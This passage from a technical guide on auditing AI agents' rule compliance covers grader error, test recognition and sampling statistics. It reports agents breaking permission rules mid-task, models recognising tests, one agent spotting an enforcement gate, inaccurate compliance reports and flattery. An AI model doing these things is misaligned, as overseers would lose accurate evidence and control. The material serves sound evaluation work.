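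Whether Codex broke a rule therefore depends on which rule the grader applies. Codex failed and the other three agents passed when graded on the instruction to do exactly what the task asks, but a strict reading of the key requirement would reverse those verdicts. Auditors can avoid this problem by settling such conflicts when they write the rule list. The 11 steps also come from only four projects, in which the later steps inherited the first step's mistake, so they represent fewer than 11 independent failures.

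Records that an agent can't alter can still be misleading. In part of the study, a gate blocked forbidden requests before they reached a mock service. The gate's log shows attempts in 5 of 90 steps, but the service's log shows none because nothing got through. Dhuri mistakenly ran those tests only behind the gate, both with and without the rules file, so the study can't show whether the file changes how often an agent would get a forbidden request through. In another case, a script meant to detect whether Codex had read the rules file returned yes for every step, including the 36 steps with no file. Testing a grader on cases with known answers catches this kind of fault quickly.

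Graders also miss cases. Dhuri's script searched the agents' final messages for signs that they had asked a person before a destructive action, and found them in 7 of 45 runs. A broader search followed by human reading raised the count to 28. The first script did not search for the phrase "decision needed from a person". Dhuri's first review covered only the messages the script had flagged, so it could remove false positives but could not find missed cases. Dhuri was also the only reviewer, and knew which condition each message came from when doing the later readings.

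An auditor who inspects only outcomes, or only the end of a job, will overlook violations along the way. In seven of the harder scenarios in *BABA-Bench*, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs but broke at least one rule in each of those runs. Among runs that achieved their outcomes but broke a permission rule, the median first breach came 42% of the way through.

The definition of a violation matters as much as the record. The career-reflection agent in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* praised or reassured users in about half of its turns, but counting only praise with real content lowered the figure to about a third for the same transcripts.

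### Following a rule without leaving evidence

Some agents follow a rule and leave nothing to show that they checked it. *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored agents' actions and explanations separately. Five models traded with simulated money in live markets for about 30 days under a hierarchy of rules, and had to state which rules they had checked before each decision. A program scored whether their trades obeyed the rules, and a language model scored whether their explanations identified the right rules and handled conflicts properly. On scales from 0 to 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.872 for obeying the rules and 0.882 for its explanations, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.847 for obeying the rules but 0.623 for its explanations.

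In one round, DeepSeek made several trades over 30 turns and obeyed every rule but mentioned none of them. Its explanation score was 0.1, and an auditor reading only the explanations would have suspected a violation. In another round, the same model said that two holdings had exceeded the 15% limit on any single asset, cited the correct rule and sold some of each to fix the breach. The report looked like careful compliance, but the program found that there had been no breach.

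The score for explanations also depends on the grader. Gemini's 0.882 fell to 0.782 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded and to 0.645 when GPT-5.5 did, although all three graders ranked Qwen3-Max last. An auditor who changes graders between the fresh session and the later one could easily measure a retention loss of that size even if the agent's retention hasn't changed.

If the office assistant's managers give approval by phone, the auditor can't tell from the mail log alone whether an outside email was allowed. The operator could require the assistant to record each approval, and the auditor would test compliance with that requirement as a separate rule. But a well-kept log is weak evidence that the assistant follows its other rules. In separate tasks in *The Compliance Gap*, agents complied 97% of the time when the job was to leave an audit trail, but skipped a required step for masking personal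 data in 96% of sessions.

### Correcting for grader error

Two numbers describe how reliable a grader is. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of rule-following occasions that it correctly passes. Flags come from both groups, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

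observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the office assistant breaks a rule on 2% of applicable occasions, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 1,000 occasions, the expected results are:

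| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Rule followed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The observed violation rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 49 of the 67 flags (73%) are false. Rule-following occasions outnumber violations by 49 to 1, so even a grader with a small error rate on those occasions produces mostly false flags. Dhuri's checkers are the extreme case, because when there are no real bugs, every flag is false however good the checker is. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%.

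The auditor needs an accurate specificity to use the formula, particularly when violations are rare. If the specificity were 97%, the same 6.7% would correspond to a true rate of 4.3%. If it were 93%, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible, so the auditor could conclude that the assumed specificity is too low or that chance has distorted the sample. A trial on 100 occasions known to be free of violations would produce about 3 false flags in the first case and 7 in the second, too small a difference to distinguish the two specificities reliably.

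Grader errors distort retention loss less, because the false alarms partly cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. If the true rate is 4% in a fresh session and 30% later, this grader reports 8.4% and 30.5%. The measured loss is 22.1 points instead of 26, which is the true loss multiplied by 0.85, the denominator of the formula. The false alarms no longer cancel in this way if the grader does worse on later work, perhaps because the transcripts are longer. If the true rate stayed at 4% but specificity fell from 95% to 90%, the auditor would measure a loss of 4.8 points when the true loss was zero.

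A person can read all 67 flags and throw out the 49 false ones, which is usually worth doing before anyone widens the check. This won't find the 2 missed violations among the 933 passes, and a random sample of 100 passes has only about a 20% chance of including at least one of them. Measuring sensitivity on examples with known violations is more practical, although invented violations may be easier to spot than real ones. Auditors can also use human labels on a random sample of a model grader's verdicts to correct the grader.

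The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same across all occasions. This is rarely true when each rule has its own script, as the faulty scripts in Voria and colleagues' study showed, so the auditor should check each rule's grader separately.

### Agents that recognize a test

Even with a perfect grader, an audit is misleading if the agent behaves well only because it has noticed the probe. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites one set of earlier audits in which some models did so in 17–21% of cases. This is a lower bound on how often they suspected a test, because a model can suspect one without writing it down.

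More realistic scenarios reduce these remarks. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to the auditing tool that researchers used on the companies' constitutions, added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting. Anthropic also rewrote the test scenarios by hand. The rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion fell by a median of 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the rewritten scenarios, and 47.3% with both.

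The realistic scenarios placed their temptations later, among routine material, and some models overlooked them. If the office assistant never opens the supplier's message, it sends no forbidden email, but it hasn't followed the rule either. The grader should record whether the agent encountered the temptation and exclude the run from the count if it didn't.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used a tougher measure of realism. They showed a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the two kinds were indistinguishable, the judge would pick the audit half the time. With the standard version of Petri, the judge picked the audit 10% of the time when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the model under test and the judge, 2% with Opus 4.8, 1% with GPT-5.5 and 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

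Their main remedy was to have the auditor draft four versions of each message. A copy of the model under test criticized each draft, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy then picked the most realistic version. This raised the win rates to 26%, 7%, 6% and 23%. In coding tests, they also ran the model inside the real software it is deployed in, such as Claude Code, which raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9% to 21%. All of these rates are well below 50%. When they started audits from the first message of 50 real coding sessions, the better of the two methods still left Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 below 20%.

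The more realistic audits also kept less closely to their intended scenarios. For GPT-5.5, the score measuring this fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Because the revised audits contained subtler requests, changes in the models' behavior can't be attributed to reduced suspicion alone. No one has measured how much recognizing a test lowers the violation rate for an ordinary loaded rule.

The auditor of a deployed agent can build tests from real sessions, while researchers without such sessions must invent a whole world. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method called LURE, which replays recorded agent work and adds a test message at the end. The resulting tests are almost as realistic as genuine conversations. For the office assistant, the auditor would copy Thursday's session and add one plausible email from a supplier. The test environment must also be realistic. In three of Dhuri's OpenCode runs,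 the agent listed the programs running on its machine, and the list showed that a gate was in place.

Inspecting real work avoids staged scenarios, but it limits the auditor to the occasions that happened to arise that week. A rare rule may have none, late work may be harder than early work, and the operator is unlikely to run the real assistant without its rules as a baseline. Real records are still a useful check on the probes. If the assistant breaks the email rule in 2% of probes but on 15 of 50 similar occasions in the mail log, the probes understate how often it breaks the rule in real work. Either the assistant recognizes the probes, or they are easier than the real occasions. The auditor can find out which by replaying some of the 15 real occasions as new probes.

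## Choosing how many rules and how many runs to check

Once auditors have a rule list and reliable graders, they must decide how many rules and runs to check. The choice depends on what they want to estimate, because an agent can follow nearly all of its rules and still break at least one in most runs.

Suppose an office assistant works under 100 rules. On a typical day, 99 of them apply once each, and the assistant follows them all. The remaining rule, to log every message in a tracking sheet, applies 901 times, and the assistant never follows it. The assistant has broken only 1% of its rules, but it broke a rule on 901 of the 1,000 occasions when one applied, or about 90%.

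### Three quantities to estimate

An operator who wants to know how much of the instruction file needs attention should ask for the share of rules broken. The share of occasions violated is a better guide to what the assistant will do at a randomly chosen moment. Neither figure reflects how serious the violations are, so an auditor may also estimate expected harm:

expected harm = sum over all rules of (occasions × violation rate × cost of one violation)

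If each missing log entry costs 10 cents, violations of the logging rule cost the company $90.10 a day. Suppose one of the other 99 rules protects customer data, and the assistant breaks it on one day in 100, at a cost of $50,000 each time. Those violations cost an average of $500 a day, more than five times as much, although on most days the records contain no violations of that rule. These cost figures are usually guesses, so the auditor should publish them with the result.

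The auditor has to choose a sampling method that suits the quantity being measured. A random draw of 20 rules from the 100 has only a 20% chance of including the logging rule. A random draw of 20 occasions from the day's 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the problem, but about 18 of the 20 would concern logging, and most of the other rules would go untested. Sampling by occasion also tends to neglect rules in rarely used files. In the software projects that Voria and colleagues studied, security rules made up 1.5% of the testable rules, but only 0.6% when the researchers weighted each rule by the number of commits that used its file.

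Published results sometimes blur the difference between counting prompts and counting responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in 4 of 328 cases (1.2% of prompts). Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users. An audit creates the same confusion if it runs each probe five times, counts a rule as broken when any run fails, and then reports the share of broken rules as a violation rate.

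### The chance of finding a broken rule

Suppose the list has 200 rules, the assistant always breaks 10 of them, and the auditor checks 20. In simple random sampling, every set of 20 rules is equally likely. The first pick misses the broken rules with probability 190/200. If it does, 189 of the remaining 199 rules are unbroken, so the next pick misses with probability 189/199, and so on:

chance of missing all 10 = (190/200) × (189/199) × ... × (171/181) ≈ 0.34

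The auditor therefore finds at least one broken rule about 66% of the time. The same calculation gives the chances for other cases:

| Broken rules among the 200 | 20 checked | 51 checked | 100 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 27% | 59% | 88% |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 50% |

An auditor who checks a modest random sample of rules will probably detect widespread failure but is likely to miss a single broken rule. If one rule out of 200 is broken, the auditor would have to check 190 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

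These figures assume that one check always exposes a broken rule. If the assistant violates each of the 10 broken rules only half the time, a single run that samples 20 rules finds a violation about 40% of the time.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose the auditor runs 60 independent checks and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of 60 clean results is (1 − p)^60. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

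(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Medical researchers use this formula when a small trial finds no side effects, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains. A shortcut, the rule of three, puts the 95% upper limit at 3/n after n clean results, or 5% for 60 checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the shortcut for samples larger than 30, and warns readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. An auditor likewise has to ask how reliably the grader catches violations. If it catches only 90% of them, the formula's limit for 60 clean checks rises from 4.9% to 5.4%.

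Low violation rates take a great many checks to establish. Kaur calculated how many clean results an evaluator needs so that a model with a given failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would complete a 520-prompt test, a typical size for a public safety benchmark, without a failure 59.4% of the time. If even one violation of a rule in 10,000 occasions is unacceptable, it makes more sense for the operator to block the action in software than to pay for a test that requires 30,000 probes without a violation.

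A clean result can still be informative when the suspected rate is higher. Kaur calculates that if an auditor is deciding whether an agent's violation rate is 1% or 0.5%, 138 clean checks halve the odds favoring 1%, and 458 cut them by a factor of ten.

The limit applies only to the kind of occasion the auditor sampled. Sixty clean probes with polite suppliers are weak evidence of how an assistant behaves with angry ones. The formula also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but each subgroup has fewer checks, so its limit is higher. If the 60 probes cover four kinds of supplier equally, the upper limit for each kind is about 18%.

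The checks must also be independent. Kaur points out that when a tester adapts each message to the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial. By that standard, each audit of an instruction in Clark and colleagues' tool would count as one trial, even if the auditor model made 20 calls.

### More rules or more runs per rule

An auditor with a fixed number of runs has to choose between testing one rule many times and testing many rules once each, or find a compromise. Sixty clean runs of one rule put an upper limit on that rule's violation rate, while sixty clean runs of different rules put an upper limit on the average rate across the list.

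Suppose the auditor samples n rules and runs each one m times. The estimate has two sources of error. The sampled rules may be easier or harder to follow than the rest, and this error depends on the between-rule variance, which measures how much violation rates differ from rule to rule. The agent may also behave differently when the auditor repeats a test. For a rule with violation rate p, a single run has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over the rules is the within-rule variance. Averaging over n rules divides both variances by n, and averaging over m runs divides only the within-rule variance by m:

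variance of the estimate = between-rule variance / n + within-rule variance / (n × m)

If the agent always or never follows each rule, as Voria and colleagues found for most rules, the variance between runs, p(1 − p), is zero and repeating a test adds no information. If the agent instead breaks every rule 5% of the time, only the total number of runs matters for estimating the average, so testing 20 rules three times each is as informative as testing 60 rules once. But an auditor who needs to know whether a particular rule ever fails must test it repeatedly. If the rule fails 5% of the time, one run has a 95% chance of missing the failure, and 60 runs reduce that chance to about 5%.

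The table shows the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) for three ways to allocate 120 runs. The average violation rate is 40%, and the rules come from a very long list.

| Design | If 80% of the variance is between rules | If 20% is between rules |
|---|---|---|
| 120 rules, 1 run each | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 40 rules, 3 runs each | 7.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 12 rules, 10 runs each | 12.8 points | 7.5 points |

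Testing more rules is at least as good in every row, but the advantage is much smaller when most of the variance is within rules. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through a similar case, where the figures imply that the within-question variance is twice the between-question variance. Running each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, and running it six times reduces it by five-ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

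Estimates of how much variation in results comes from differences between test items, and how much from differences between repeated runs, vary widely. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, 79.7% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most.

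Agents can be less consistent. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need several steps and tools. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between questions, was 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest level and 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest. By the formula above, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about 12% for GPT-5 and 45% for GPT-4o.

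Both studies measured task success, so their figures may not hold for rule-following. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each item, because one run per item is not enough to separate the two variances. They used a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, so an auditor should run the pilot at the deployed agent's own settings.

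An auditor who wants to rank similar rules needs far more runs than one who wants an average. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit of the brands that chatbots recommend, found that a single query was usually enough to distinguish its combinations of model and question by how many brands the answers named. But it estimated that distinguishing five versions of one question about gifts would take 56 queries per version, and its data were consistent with needing far more.

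#### Including the cost of writing probes

The comparison so far treats a new rule as no more expensive than another run of an old one. In practice, someone has to write and check a probe for each new rule. Let C be the cost of preparing a rule and c the cost of a run, so that n rules with m runs each cost n × (C + mc). For a fixed budget, the variance of the estimate is proportional to:

(between + within / m) × (C + mc)

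Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two of them, between × C and within × c, don't depend on m. The other two, between × mc and within × C / m, have the smallest sum when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

m = √[(within / between) × (C / c)]

Suppose a probe costs $20 to prepare and 50 cents to run, so C/c is 40. If 80% of the variance is between rules, within/between is 0.25, and the best number of runs per probe is √10, or about 3. If only 20% is between rules, the best number is about 13. The choice doesn't have to be exact. On Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, running each problem five times instead of the best number, 1.6, would have widened the interval by only 9%.

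#### When the list is short

The first term of the variance formula is meant for samples that are a small part of a long list. When the sample is a larger share of the list, the auditor can multiply that term by roughly the share of rules left unchecked. Checking 120 of 200 rules, for example, reduces the term to about 40%. If the assistant has 40 rules and the auditor tests all of them, the term disappears, and the only remaining sampling error comes from variation between runs.

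An auditor therefore has to state whether a result describes only these 40 rules or similar rules too. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all of a model's runs as if each were independent, the interval was about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems they tested.

### Outputs from the same session

Grouping also affects inspections of real work. Suppose the auditor reads 15 outputs from each of 50 sessions. Outputs from one session share a context, so if the email rule drops out of that context, several outputs may break the rule. The 750 outputs therefore contain less information than 750 outputs from separate sessions.

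To find out how much less, let each output have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two outputs from the same session. The sum of m outputs has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Adding these and dividing by m² gives the variance of a session's average:

variance of a session's average = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Without correlation, the variance would be σ²/m, so the term in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. With 15 outputs per session and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2. The 750 outputs therefore give about as much precision as 750 / 5.2 = 144 independent ones. If the assistant commits a violation in 10% of outputs, the 95% interval is about ±4.9 percentage points, while a calculation that ignored the grouping would give ±2.1.

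Reading more outputs from the same sessions won't help much, because at this correlation 50 sessions are equivalent to at most 50 / 0.3 = 167 independent outputs, however many are read. Reading 3 outputs from each of 250 sessions takes the same effort as reading 15 from each of 50, but is equivalent to 469 independent outputs. When sessions differ in length, the average number of outputs per session is a reasonable substitute for m, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

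A model's answers to different questions about the same rule can also be highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has about 45 questions per rule. The average correlation within a rule was about 0.90, so the design effect was around 40 and the whole benchmark gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. A model's score of 75% had a margin of error of ±7.5 points, compared with ±1.2 points if every question had been independent. The correlation may be different for rules that an agent has to obey, because the benchmark's rules described equipment faults and the models had to recommend repairs.

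An auditor gains little by having the same model grade an item ten times. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Some published formulas ignore these correlations. Mustahsan and colleagues derive the correct split between questions and runs, but they also give a standard error that treats every run as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* rejects that calculation for repeated answers to the same question.

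Grouping checks by session also weakens the evidence when no violations are found. If 60 checks from four sessions of 15 find no violations, the same correlation of 0.3 means they provide about as much information as 11.5 independent checks, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 5% to roughly 23%. Kaur treats this kind of conversion as an approximation and recommends calculating the published figure with a beta-binomial model, which lets the violation rate vary between groups.

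Taking an assistant through 300 steps of work is expensive, so an auditor may save one session at step 300 and run 50 probes from copies of it. But if a compaction happened to remove the email rule from that session, all 50 probes would run without it. Running five probes from each of ten saved sessions would give much better evidence about the assistant in general.

### Ways to draw the sample

Simple random sampling requires only a list of the rules. Other designs also use what the auditor already knows about risks and costs.

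| Design | How the auditor draws the sample | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Every set of the chosen size is equally likely | Easy to draw and analyze | It may contain no serious rules |
| Stratified | Sort the rules into groups and draw at random from each | Every group is represented | The auditor must know the size of each group |
| Cluster | Draw whole sessions or files and check everything in them | Fewer sessions to set up | The design effect can be large |
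| Risk-weighted | Give riskier rules a higher chance of selection | It usually finds more failures | The estimate needs weights and may be unstable |

Suppose 40 of the 200 rules concern money, customer data or deletion. The auditor draws 20 of these serious rules and 20 of the 160 routine ones, and finds that the assistant breaks 6 of the serious rules and 2 of the routine ones. Reporting 8 broken rules out of 40, or 20%, would overstate the share of all rules broken, because serious rules make up half the sample but only a fifth of the list.

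The remedy is to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection. A serious rule had a chance of 20/40, so each one in the sample represents 2 rules. A routine rule had a chance of 20/160, so each represents 8:

estimated number of broken rules = 6 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 28, or 14% of 200

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it also works when rules have different chances of selection. Every rule needs some chance of selection, because otherwise nothing in the sample would represent it. Very small chances are also a problem, because a rule with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 broken rules if it is sampled and the assistant breaks it. A variant called the Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of the known number of rules on the list, which usually makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

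The even split is good for finding failures, but Neyman allocation, a standard method, estimates the overall failure rate more precisely. It assigns checks to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its results. If the assistant breaks 30% of serious rules and 10% of routine ones, 40 checks should include about 11 serious rules and 29 routine ones. This lowers the standard error from 5.2 percentage points to 4.7, but the expected number of broken rules found falls from 8 to about 6.

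### Finding failures and estimating their rate

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) tested whether the sampling design that finds the most failures also gives the best estimate of the failure rate. It used 17 language models that other developers had trained to classify code. The models detected duplicated code, security vulnerabilities or signs of technical debt (shortcuts that make software harder to maintain). The study replicated earlier work on these designs, most of which had used models that classify images.

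Asgari and colleagues compared simple random sampling with 12 designs that use a risk score for each input, such as the model's confidence in its answer. Each design chose 200 inputs in each of 30 repetitions. The researchers counted the failures in each sample and compared its estimate of the model's accuracy with the accuracy on the full test set. The table shows results for simple random sampling, the KCenterHT design with the score that gave it the lowest error, and the combination of design and score that found the most failures.

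| Task | Design | Failures found in 200 checks | Typical error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | Simple random | 41 | 2.5 points |
| | KCenterHT | 42 | 1.9 points |
| | RHC-S | 97 | 9.4 points |
| Technical debt | Simple random | 80 | 3.4 points |
| | KCenterHT | 80 | 2.1 points |
| | MCUCB | 126 | 4.0 points |
| Vulnerabilities | Simple random | 77 | 3.4 points |
| | KCenterHT | 76 | 2.8 points |
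| | DeepEST | 95 | 8.4 points |

The sampling methods that gave the best estimates found fewer failures than some others. KCenterHT groups inputs with similar risk scores and samples at random within each group, so it covers the whole range of risk. It found about as many failures as simple random sampling. RHC-S and DeepEST concentrate on risky inputs and found many more failures, but their estimates were much worse, even after the researchers corrected for the unequal chances of selection.

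The conflict was milder for MCUCB, which directs later checks to groups where earlier checks found failures. On technical debt, it found 58% more failures than simple random sampling, and its typical error was only slightly larger. On vulnerabilities, with the same risk score, it found only two more failures and had a larger error.

The study also shows that the error of a weighted estimate can depend heavily on the choice of estimator and risk score. In one comparison on duplicated code, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator had a typical error of 34.9 points, while the Hájek estimator had 6.3 with the same sampling method and risk score. With a different risk score, the typical error was 1.9 points for Horvitz–Thompson and 3.0 for Hájek.

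These results apply only partly to agents. Each test used a single piece of code with a known label rather than a long session. The models also failed far more often than an operator would tolerate for an important rule. The risk scores come from the models' outputs, so the researchers had to run a model on every input before choosing which ones to inspect. This resembles choosing which recorded actions a person should review. An auditor choosing which probes to run has no outputs yet and must rely on information like the seriousness of a rule or its past violations.

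An auditor can sensibly keep two separate samples, a random or stratified one for estimating the violation rate and a risk-weighted one for finding failures. Adding failures from the risk-weighted sample to the random sample without weights would inflate the estimated rate.

### When to check everything

If a script can check a rule against existing records with almost no effort, the auditor has no reason to sample and can run it on every applicable occasion. The auditor can then use sampling only for rules that need a person's judgement or an expensive model grader. In Voria and colleagues' study, scripts checked rules against commits 18,594 times, which would have been a huge task for human reviewers.

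Voria and colleagues recommend continuous automated checks because you can infer little about the other rules from checking a handful. Their argument is strongest for very small samples. With 37.3% of the measured rules never followed, a random sample of three rules would contain no ignored rules about 25% of the time, but a sample of ten would contain none less than 1% of the time. A random sample can therefore show that an agent ignores many of its rules, but it can't identify all the ignored rules, and an operator needs that full list to fix them.

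Checking every rule removes the error from sampling rules but not the error from faulty scripts, so the reviewer should spend some time checking the scripts. Even if grading uses few resources, probes may use many, because the agent still has to do the work.

An audit can check some rules fully and sample the rest. Suppose the office assistant has 40 rules, and accurate scripts can check 25 of them against the week's records. The scripts find that the assistant breaks 3. A reviewer has time to examine 5 of the other 15, chosen at random, and finds 2 broken. Each of those 5 represents 3 rules, so the estimate for the 15 is 6 broken rules, and the total is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. The true total could be anywhere from 5 to 15, depending on the 10 unchecked rules. Examining 5 more of them would halve that range, but running the scripts again on the same records would not narrow it.

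## Widening the check after a failure

Widening means checking more rules, occasions or agents because a check failed. Suppose an office assistant emails a supplier without a manager's approval in one probe out of twenty. The auditor records a violation rate of 5%, but the failure is also a reason to suspect that something else is wrong. The auditor can look for other problems in four directions.

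| What the auditor adds | Example | What the extra checks reveal |
|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same rule | The same supplier probe, 20 more times | How often the assistant breaks this rule |
| Related rules | The rules on customer data and on logging outside emails | Whether other rules fail too |
| The same rule in other contexts | The supplier probe at step 50, at step 300 and after a compaction | At which points in the work the rule fails |
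| Other agents with the same file | The sales team's assistant | How many agents have the problem |

Rules can be related by topic, by source file, or by whether they forbid or require something. If a compaction removes an instruction file, all the rules in it may fail together, whatever their topics. In Gamage's experiment, the agent stopped following a ban but kept following a requirement, so when a ban fails late in a session, it makes sense to test other bans first. The auditor can record each rule's topic, source file and type (ban or requirement) on the rule list in advance.

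### Steps after a failure

The following procedure borrows from factory inspection, ecology and election auditing, because research on agents offers little guidance on when to widen.

1. **Confirm the failure.** The auditor reads the transcript to check that the rule applied and that the grader was right, then repeats the probe. A grader that wrongly flags 5% of rule-following occasions will raise at least one false alarm in 64% of audits with 20 checks, even if the agent never breaks a rule. But clean repeats don't cancel a real violation. An agent that breaks a rule 30% of the time will pass three repeats in a row 34% of the time.
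2. **Choose the direction.** If the rule fails in almost every repeat, further runs add little, and the auditor should move on to related rules. If it fails only occasionally, varying the context is more useful. If a violation could do serious harm, the auditor should check other agents with the same file first, because they may be causing that harm already.
3. **Set the limit.** Before running anything, the auditor writes down the maximum number of extra checks and the result that would justify another round.
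4. **Stop, or check everything.** The auditor stops when a round finds no new failures, and moves to a full check of the group when failures keep appearing. If the budget runs out first, the auditor reports the group as unresolved, and the operator may have to suspend the agent.

### Acceptance sampling

Factory inspectors use fixed rules to decide when to look further. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) sets out such rules in full. According to NIST, the US standards institute, an earlier edition became the international standard ISO 2859, and the basic tables have stayed the same.

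In double sampling, an inspector decides whether to accept or reject a lot, a batch of items made under essentially the same conditions. The inspector accepts the lot if the first sample contains few defective items and rejects it if the sample contains many. If the number falls in between, the inspector draws a second sample of the same size and decides based on the number of defective items in both samples combined.

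An auditor could apply a similar plan to the email rule. Suppose the assistant passes with no violations in 20 probes and fails with three or more. After one or two violations, the auditor runs 20 more probes, and the assistant passes if the total is three or less. The chance of needing the second batch depends on the true violation rate:

| True violation rate | Chance of a second batch | Average number of probes |
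|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 26.5 |
| 10% | 56% | 31.1 |
| 30% | 3% | 20.7 |

The plan saves effort because it rarely needs a second sample when the first gives a clear answer. But the standard requires the inspector to draw each sample from the entire lot, so the second sample only adds evidence about the lot as a whole and doesn't search around a failure.

The standard also adjusts inspection from one lot to the next. When inspectors reject two of five or fewer consecutive lots, they switch from normal to tightened inspection, which makes it harder for a lot to pass. They return to normal after accepting five consecutive lots. If they reject five lots during tightened inspection, they stop using the sampling procedure until the producer has corrected the problem. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the same numbers for the international version. Inspectors apply these switches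 separately to each class of defect, so by the same logic, repeated missing log entries would not tighten the checks on customer data.

For the office assistant, a lot could be one week's work. But the rules in ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) are meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. An update to the model, the instruction file or the surrounding software changes the process, so five good weeks before an update are weak evidence about the week after it. A separate part of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), covers isolated lots, where switching rules don't apply. The first audit after an update is more like an isolated lot, so the auditor should restart the count of good and bad weeks.

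An agent can break a rule in one run and follow it in the next, whereas a factory bolt that is too short will be too short every time an inspector measures it. The auditor therefore has to define a "broken" rule by a rate, such as violations on more than 5% of occasions.

### Searching around a failure

Ecologists have a method for searching the area around a find. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989) describes surveys of rare birds in which observers find nothing at most sites, but a sighting at one site often means more birds are nearby. The same reasoning applies to tracing the sexual partners of people with an infection.

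Before sampling, the surveyor defines a neighborhood for every unit, without using the survey results, and sets a condition for widening the search, such as seeing at least one bird. The surveyor then draws a random sample. Whenever a sampled unit meets the condition, the surveyor adds its whole neighborhood, and does the same for every added unit that meets it. The search stops when no newly added unit meets the condition. In Thompson's illustration, the map has 400 squares, and each square's neighbors are the squares directly above, below, left and right. An initial sample of 10 squares grows to 45.

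Two of an agent's rules might be neighbors if they share a topic, file or tool. A failure of the email rule could lead the auditor to a rule on customer data, then to one on deleting records, and so on through much of the list. *Adaptive two-stage sequential double sampling* (2018) notes that surveyors using Thompson's method can't control the final sample size. It cites an alternative from Salehi and Smith's *Two-stage sequential sampling* (2005), a design that needs no neighborhoods and keeps the sample size within a reasonable bound.

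Thompson's method also assumes that a surveyor who visits a square finds everything in it. If an agent breaks a rule only some of the time, one clean run can end the search before the auditor reaches other broken rules nearby. An average over the enlarged sample is biased because the auditor checked more heavily near failures.

### An example with ten blocks of rules

Suppose the assistant has 200 rules, and the auditor sorts them by topic into ten blocks of 20. The auditor checks two random rules in each block and, if either fails, checks the other 18 in that block. This is a simple case of the design described in *Stratified Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989), in which the surveyor samples every group before widening the sample. For now, assume that one check always exposes a broken rule.

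If ten rules are broken and all of them are in one block, half of that block's rules are broken. The chance that the first stage finds at least one is:
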